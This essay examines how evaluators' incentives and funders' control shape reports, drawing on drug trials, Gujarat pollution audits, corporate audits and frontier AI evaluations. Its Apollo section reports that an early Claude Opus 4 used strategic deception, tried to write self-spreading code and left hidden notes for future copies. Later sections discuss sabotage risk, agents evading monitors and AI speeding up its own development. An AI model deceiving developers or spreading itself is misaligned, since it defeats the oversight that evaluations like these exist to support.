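About two people received the vaccine for each one who received the placebo. An efficacy of 79 percent among 141 cases therefore implies roughly 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group, and 76 percent among 190 cases implies about 62 and 128. So about 20 of the 49 additional cases were in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group, which alone would give an efficacy of only about 65 percent.

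Forty-nine cases are too few to show that the vaccine was working less well. Even the original estimate had a margin of error from about 70 to 85 percent, so 79 and 76 percent are statistically hard to tell apart. Nobody disputed that the vaccine worked, but the board objected that the company had led with an older, higher number when it had newer data.

AstraZeneca could partly defend its announcement because it had fixed the data cut-off date in advance, which is good practice because it stops a company from choosing the day on which the results look best. But the data were 33 days old when the company announced them, and a pre-specified analysis does not justify leaving out newer, less favorable figures that are already available. The full paper, published that September, put efficacy at 74 percent, at the top of the board's range.

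The AstraZeneca dispute took three days and Dong's took more than six years, largely because nobody needed AstraZeneca's consent to contradict it. The board already had the newer data, while Kahn never obtained the final data from his own trial. The board could also report to someone other than the company, and NIAID had signed no contract giving AstraZeneca control over what NIAID published. NIAID also had a motive to act, since its parent agency had endorsed the 79 percent figure the day before. AstraZeneca would have gained very little by holding out, because it wanted authorization from the FDA, which would examine the data itself.

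The disagreement was also easy to settle, because AstraZeneca was already checking the fuller analysis and only had to finish. By contrast, more cases would not have resolved the argument between Olivieri and Apotex over whether a drug that helped some patients was good enough.

NIAID moved quickly, but it did not explain what was outdated or how much it mattered, as Gale (2021) noted. For some hours in the middle of a pandemic, the public knew only that American officials distrusted a vaccine announcement. The board's estimate came out through a leak. It would have been better to publish it with a short explanation.

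In an ordinary industry trial, a board may have only the sponsor to write to. The AstraZeneca board's independence mattered a good deal, but the public learned of its objection because NIAID was free to speak.

### Registering trials and posting results

A contract clause or a monitoring board is of little use to outsiders who don't know that a trial exists. By 2005, journals and drug companies had agreed that companies would register all drug trials beyond Phase 1, the first small safety tests, on public databases before starting them, according to Psychiatric News. The journal editors also made registration a condition of publication. Registration makes a trial much harder to hide. It also lets readers compare a published article with the original plan, which can reveal whether a company changed the main question after seeing the results. Sedley wanted a similar register for research commissioned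 by the British government.

In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress also required the sponsor or another responsible party to post the results of many drug and medical device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, normally within a year of the trial's primary completion date. The results must include the main and secondary outcomes and any adverse events. The law covers trials with a site in the United States, trials under an FDA application to test a new product, and trials of American-made products exported for research, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm's guide. It exempts Phase 1 trials. The law took a long time to have much effect, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* dates its effective start to trials with results due after January 2018.

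A company can still veto an investigator's article, but this duty requires it to release the numbers. Those numbers come without the investigator's interpretation and can arrive up to a year after the trial, too late for an investigator like Olivieri who wants to warn the people taking the drug.

### How many results are still missing

Compliance is far from complete. In an internal analysis, the FDA found that 29.6 percent of trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the website. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding (2026) notes that the agency did not say which period it examined. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) reports a lower missing share, 21.5 percent, from an independent tracking tool.

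TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, blames the gap between the two estimates on a badly written law. FDA staff have to go through a trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. Even by the lower estimate, about one trial in five is without results.

Not all of these are cases of deliberately hiding bad results. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", and in some cases he was no doubt right. But the list also included publicly funded trials, and TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where reporting a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. The patients who volunteered lose out in either case, but a reminder that may be enough to get a busy professor to report won't persuade a company that is protecting a drug.

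The FDA can fine such a company up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, if it fails to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice of noncompliance. That is a lot of money for a small biotech firm, but it would have been trivial for the maker of a drug like Synthroid. It is roughly 1 percent of what Dong's team thought patients could save each year by switching brands.

The FDA had not charged the penalty by mid-2026. McDermott reports that the agency sent 232 preliminary notices but only eight formal ones between 2013 and spring 2026. The penalty column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices was still empty in July. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

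Formal notices seem to work. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) found that the few the FDA had issued were highly successful in getting results posted. The FDA's list shows a response letter for six of the eight notices, between three and a half and ten months after the notice. UAEM petitioned the agency to impose fines and to publish its preliminary notices. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

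The FDA's best argument for sending reminders, which it gave to the magazine Undark, is that automated email makes better use of its resources than reviewing trials one at a time. TranspariMED, which had suggested the approach, expects it to bring out hundreds of missing results, having seen similar reminders work in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted the FDA to start imposing fines. These views are partly compatible, because reminders will probably resolve most of the careless cases and the FDA would then have fewer excuses for not fining the rest.

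European regulators have recently moved faster. In May 2026 TranspariMED publicized an academic study that found that half of European drug trials had breached a new transparency law. After 20 health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency began publishing the share of overdue results each quarter. The latest figure is below 10 percent (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). The two figures may not measure the same thing, so compliance may not have improved fivefold in a few months. Assessing compliance precisely requires data on deadline extensions, and regulators do not appear to check whether the documents companies upload contain everything the law requires. Earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data.

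Companies seem to report more reliably when a regulator has asked for a particular study. *Study*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to new approvals. Companies completed them for nearly nine drugs in ten, and published the results of the vast majority of the completed studies. The FDA knows which studies it is waiting for, and the company will need the agency's goodwill again.

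Medicine has made large trials much harder to hide than they were in the 1990s. Anyone can now look up what a company promised to measure and see whether the results are late. But a researcher who wants to explain those results, or warn patients before the company is ready, still needs a contract that permits it and an employer willing to defend it. The 2007 law only requires someone to post the data, and even that requirement is weak as long as companies can reasonably expect never to pay a fine.

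## How much does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Medicine's rules on contracts, registration and posting mostly govern what happens to a trial's result. The drug company is still free to choose the investigator and pay for the trial. Both powers can influence the result before the company has any need to block it, because an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to please the client.

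### When softening a report pays

An evaluator who thinks only about money will soften a report when

G > p × C

Here G is the expected gain in future work from softening the report, p is the chance that someone finds out, and C is what the evaluator would then lose.

As an invented example, suppose another contract with the same company would bring the evaluator a profit of $100,000. The company is 30 percent likely to offer it after a harsh report and 80 percent likely after a soft one, so softening the report raises the evaluator's expected profit by $50,000. Softening also brings a 5 percent chance that the evaluator is exposed and loses $600,000 of other work, an expected cost of $30,000. On average, the evaluator gains $20,000 by softening the report. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how four remedies would change this calculation.

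| Remedy | Term it changes | Gain from softening | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| A lottery assigns evaluators | G | $0 | $30,000 |
| Rechecks raise the chance of detection to 20% | p | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| The penalty doubles | C | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Companies must announce dismissals, so a harsh report leaves a 60% chance of more work | G | $20,000 | $30,000 |

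All four remedies work here, but only because the next contract is fairly small. If it were worth $300,000, only the lottery would still work.

Paying evaluators from a central fund also lowers G, since the company can no longer withhold a fee or add to it. But if the company still chooses the evaluator, the whole $50,000 in this example remains. A higher fee can make things worse by making the next contract more attractive. A higher fee helps only if someone other than the company assigns the work and stops giving it to evaluators who mislead. A bonus for accuracy raises C if someone checks whether the evaluations are accurate.

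Real evaluators are not this calculating. Many would refuse to mislead anyone for any amount of money, and others may favor a client without noticing. Researchers have studied how real evaluators behave by changing the incentives of working auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

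Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, a lottery picked the auditor and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to recheck a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500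 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants without warning the auditors. These rechecks showed how reliable the ordinary system was.

The auditors' reports were very unreliable. For particulates in smoke, auditors reported 93 percent of the ordinary plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The rechecks found 59 percent over the limit and only 19 percent in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing readings that looked safe rather than lowering real ones. Across all pollutants, auditors reported legal readings about 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks found them.

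The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. It also removed about 70 percent of the average understatement of pollution. Some false reporting remained, since 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant that had not chosen it.

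A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The reductions came mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

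The emissions estimate is less robust than the reports estimate because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the lottery, the central payment and the rechecks, because the researchers applied them together. They had too few plants to test each part alone, and doubted that some parts would work without the others. If a plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor can accept a higher fee and keep reporting favorably. A lottery won't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Rechecks do little to deter an auditor whose reputation for leniency still brings in clients.

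Two findings hint that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks affected what auditors reported. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent recheck of one of their clients, presumably because they had learned that such plants could be rechecked. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time. The bonus can't fully explain the higher readings, because auditors under the new system were already reporting higher readings in the first year.

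### Do sponsored drug trials favor the sponsor?

The evidence from medicine is weaker, because nobody assigns drug trials to investigators at random, but there is much more of it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organization Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

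The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), so someone who reads only the conclusion of a sponsored paper runs a greater risk of being misled.

Companies can reasonably reply that they may be testing better products. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists this among the possible explanations. The Cochrane figures can't rule it out, because a company that has already dropped its weak candidates should get more good results than a university that hasn't.

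*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across 509 published trials, companies tested more effective drugs but also picked weaker competitors to test them against. Even when trials compared the same two drugs, a drug's advantage was larger if its maker had sponsored the trial. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, or 49 percent of the average advantage of 0.35.

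Most of this difference arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, length and the patients enrolled explained little. So sponsorship seems to have mattered more by giving the company a say in which trials were published than by making investigators friendlier. That is a reason to value trial registration, and the effect was smaller among registered trials. However, only 12 percent of the sample was registered, and attitudes to openness were also changing in the same years.

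More recent figures show the same association. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely higher than in trials generally.

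### Announcing that an auditor has left

Financial markets have the same conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Listed companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told Congress that companies should have to rotate auditors, but the 2002 reforms did not require it.

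American rules instead make it hard for a company to get rid of its auditor quietly. According to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, a listed company must file a public notice within four business days if it dismisses its auditor, or if the auditor resigns or declines to stand for reappointment. Perkins Coie (2023), another law firm, says the company must disclose whether its board or audit committee approved the change, and whether the auditor had recently qualified its opinion of the accounts or refused to give one. The company must also disclose any disagreements with the auditor during its last two financial years and the months since.

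Under SEC (2008) guidance, a company that changes auditors must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of the reasons for the change. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too.

The rule allows a company to dismiss its auditor but makes doing so less attractive, so the auditor has less to gain by giving in. It also alerts investors to a possible problem. Its main weakness is that if an auditor gives in without arguing, there may be no disagreement to disclose. The rule would have suited Second Sight, which did argue. Under a similar rule, the Post Office would have had to describe the dispute over its prosecution files when it gave Second Sight notice, and to ask the firm whether it accepted that explanation.

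### When access takes the place of a fee

Many evaluators of frontier AI models refuse fees from the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free credits. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a reason to soften a report. It can't study an unreleased model unless the company grants access, so the prospect of future access can tempt it as another contract would.

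The temptation may well be stronger for AI evaluators than for auditors in Gujarat. An audit team there could work for up to 15 plants a year and replace a plant that dropped it. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that loses one of them as a client can't get the same information elsewhere.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about these effects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models to assess whether AI agents could start operating inside the companies without permission. None of the four could veto the public report. But METR's need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its judgments, as it did in the later Hugging Face investigation, and here it also affected the design of the study. METR let companies withdraw silently until they had approved the release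 of their information, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary good practice. But nobody outside can check whether a flattering claim with equally poor support would also have been left out, which is what matters. Avoiding comparisons was probably a bigger loss for readers, since a regulator or customer would want to know which company is the most careless.

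Refusing fees still helps. It prevents a company from rewarding a particular result with money, and an evaluator funded by donors who value independence has more to lose by misleading people. But those donors may also tempt the evaluator to report alarming findings, because people who give money to study AI risks may find an alarming report more interesting than a reassuring one.

Scarcity also gives evaluators some power, because a company that shuts out a respected evaluator may struggle to find another whose approval means as much. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more where there are few auditors. But they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need a regulator's oversight to keep reports reliable.

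The Gujarat remedies would be hard to copy in full. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more volunteered than it needed. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a company works, so assigning evaluators by a new lottery every year would waste much of that effort. Longer assignments would be better, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated financial audits.

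A lottery also works only if the company has to give the chosen evaluator access. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits, yet around 30 percent filed none in a given year, and the most polluting plants seem to have been especially likely not to file under the ordinary system. METR's pilot was voluntary, and the group had said earlier, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that any expansion of its auditing would depend partly on whether governments required access and whether companies were keen to give it.

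Rechecking an AI evaluation is difficult for a similar reason. An engineering college could take another sample from the same chimney ten days later, but a second AI evaluator would need the same model version and internal documents, which the company controls. The second evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model can complete a task. It might still reasonably disagree with the first about whether an agent would try to escape its monitors, because no instrument can settle that question.

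The disclosure rule from financial auditing would be easier to adapt, because it needs neither a large pool of evaluators nor a second evaluation of the model. An AI company would have to announce that it had ended an evaluator's access, describe any recent disagreements and publish the evaluator's response. METR's pilot let companies withdraw without disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The rule would also need a public record of which evaluators have access. A listed company has to replace an auditor it dismisses, but an AI company can stop inviting an evaluator, and outsiders wouldn't notice unless the invitation had been public.

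## What have AI companies done with unwelcome reports on their products and models?

An AI company that invites an evaluator usually decides how much of the result the public can read. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned two reviews within about two years of each other. It published an outside audit of its civil rights record in full, but released only a short summary of an assessment of its effects in India.

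### Facebook's two reviews

Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed for the audit, according to Relman Colfax (2020), the law firm that helped conduct it. In May 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, to lead the work. Murphy and Cacace, a partner at the law firm, write in their final report that they chose their topics partly by interviewing more than 100 civil rights organizations. Facebook's critics therefore had some say in the scope, which is rare in a commissioned evaluation.

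The final report, about 100 pages long, came out on 8 July 2020. The auditors found "serious setbacks" (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). They criticized Facebook for leaving up posts by President Trump that clearly violated its policies on hate speech and voter suppression, and for exempting politicians from fact-checking (WGBH, 2020). In *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, Sandberg (2020), Facebook's chief operating officer, accepted that the company had a long way to go but did not promise to make every change the auditors wanted.

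The company created a senior civil rights post and filled it in early 2021, but it kept the exemption for politicians until it abandoned fact-checking in the United States in 2025. So full publication let the public read the auditors' reasons, but the auditors still had no power over the decisions they cared about most.

In late 2019, Facebook commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to study its human rights risks in India, and the firm interviewed 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society groups, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. The subject became much more sensitive in 2020, when the Wall Street Journal reported that a Facebook executive in India had opposed applying the company's hate speech rules to a politician from the ruling party.

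By January 2022, Facebook had still released nothing from its human rights impact assessment of India. In APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India*, a joint letter to Facebook's director of human rights, campaigners cited a press report that her team had taken steps that could be seen as narrowing the assessment. Foley Hoag said its work was continuing.

Meta released a summary that July. According to TIME, the summary disclosed that people had told Foley Hoag about alleged political bias in content moderation, but that the firm had not assessed whether the bias existed. Without the full report or the firm's instructions, outsiders can't tell whether Foley Hoag thought it couldn't answer the question or Facebook had excluded the question from the assessment. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) reports that Meta said it had no plans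 to publish anything more.

A company can have good reasons to withhold part of such an assessment, since people who criticize a government may face reprisals if readers can identify them. But that would justify removing names and identifying details, not nearly all of the analysis. A company that writes its own summary can also choose which criticisms to include and how to word them, and readers can't check those choices.

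### Two audits of hiring software

A company can also mislead people about what an audit covered, even when it lets them read the audit. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In January 2021 it announced that ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. But ORCAA had examined only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

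HireVue announced at the same time that it was giving up facial analysis, so a reader could easily have concluded that the auditors had checked that feature too. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the audit, objected that it did not support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. Narrow audits like ORCAA's are often sensible, but HireVue was wrong to describe this one as if it had been broad.

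Pymetrics, which screened job applicants using computer games, handled its audit better. It paid Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University to inspect its source code and data, and in 2021 they published a paper that disclosed the funding and described the contract. They had kept the right to publish an unfavorable result. They mainly checked whether pymetrics correctly applied the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group.

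The software passed, so pymetrics never had to tolerate a damaging report, and its good behavior is weaker evidence than it looks. Some pymetrics employees were also co-authors of the paper, and the team did not test whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at a job. The paper disclosed these facts, so readers could allow for them. HireVue's announcement left out the facts readers needed to do the same.

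### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The evaluators in these audits studied products already on sale. Evaluators of frontier models sometimes see a model before its release, when a bad result could still stop or delay the release.

Anthropic gave an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether AI models deceive people. To test this, Apollo gives a model a goal and places it in an invented situation where deceiving its developers would help it achieve that goal. The early version used strategic deception more than any model Apollo had previously studied. Among other things, it tried to write self-spreading code and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version publicly or inside the company.

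Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the technical document released with it. The company said that its own staff had seen similar problems in the early version, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had changed the training. It traced part of the problem to training data it had accidentally left out.

Apollo had tested a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, so the two organizations did not necessarily disagree about the released version. Apollo also thought the attempted sabotage would probably have failed in practice, and it had deliberately tested the model in extreme scenarios. News reports that Anthropic had ignored a warning were therefore unfair, or at least incomplete.

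The finding seems to have contributed to a better safeguard, though Anthropic's own tests might have led to the same changes. It did not stop the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic responded, as Chicago's police had to RAND, that the evaluators had tested an old version. It had more evidence for this response than Chicago did because it had retested the model for similar behavior. But that evidence came from Anthropic itself, and the system card contained no Apollo test of the final version, which would have been the natural way to show that the changes had worked.

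### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's early work for Anthropic was more like peer review than model testing. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models posed little risk, and METR assessed the argument.

The first report, in the summer of 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see what it planned to withhold from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed about the level of risk but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that the process would not hold up against a developer that tried to game it.

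METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. METR then reviewed a revised version, dated 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. Readers could therefore see that the text had changed after the first review, which they usually can't when an evaluator comments on drafts in private.

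A harsher review followed in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and noted from its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that happened to favor its case and mattered more because the survey was small. METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, when AI could speed up research dangerously while people still did part of the work.

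METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. If METR had given only a verdict on the risk, readers would have learned that the two organizations agreed but missed the warning that Anthropic's way of reaching such conclusions was unreliable.

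Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so the review could not have changed its release. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to account for the expected changes. METR still recommended that people read the original, which was a good decision because an updated review alone would have made Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was. The visible effect was on the report's text, but METR also recommended better surveys and earlier indicators of AI progress, which might improve later decisions.

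METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its deployment on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. The company had provided only a little extra information about the model's abilities.

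In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review of how Anthropic assessed the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after it saw the draft. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on evaluators, and they expected future terms to be different.

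### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

By then METR had nearly finished a larger investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about this. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for itself, includes an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. Anthropic must also be able to plausibly attribute the change to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

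In its public *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

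In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of two. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was literally consistent with its best estimate, but didn't show how close to the threshold the company thought it was. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

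METR published that review on 5 November together with its main findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records, including test scores for unreleased models. As usual, it accepted free credits but no fee. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

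METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly this number rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
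| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the tests are. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

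METR's overall judgment also relied on evidence the public can't see, and its team was not unanimous. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It estimated, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

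Whether this means that Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on how the threshold is defined. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thought from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it. That is a reasonable reading, but METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the "fastest sustained" period that Anthropic's rule requires. Also, if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level, and the rule, at least in Cotra's summary, does not specify whether that is enough.

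Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra offers a way to reconcile this with a mere doubling of progress. Models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and that only the methods are now improving faster, by a factor of m. Then:

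overall pace = ½ + ½ × m

For the overall pace to be 2, m has to be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. But finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally and experimental computing power grows as before, the effective amount of research work has to grow by a factor of m squared, which is between four and nine. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

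Cotra's figure is close to the 12 in the polls, but this is weak confirmation because employees voted with emoji, METR regarded the result as very loose evidence, and different assumptions would have given her a different answer. The calculation still shows that the two numbers are compatible, so finding the polls hard to believe is not enough reason to reject METR's estimate.

### What Anthropic withheld, and what it changed

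Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to point out where its findings depended on something it couldn't show. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions left some conclusions easier to check than others. The public can see the test scores behind the estimate of roughly double the pace. But Cotra reports that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause, which is the second part of the threshold. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Governments probably need to check the bottleneck finding most, because it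 concerns how much time they have.

Anthropic did not dispute METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

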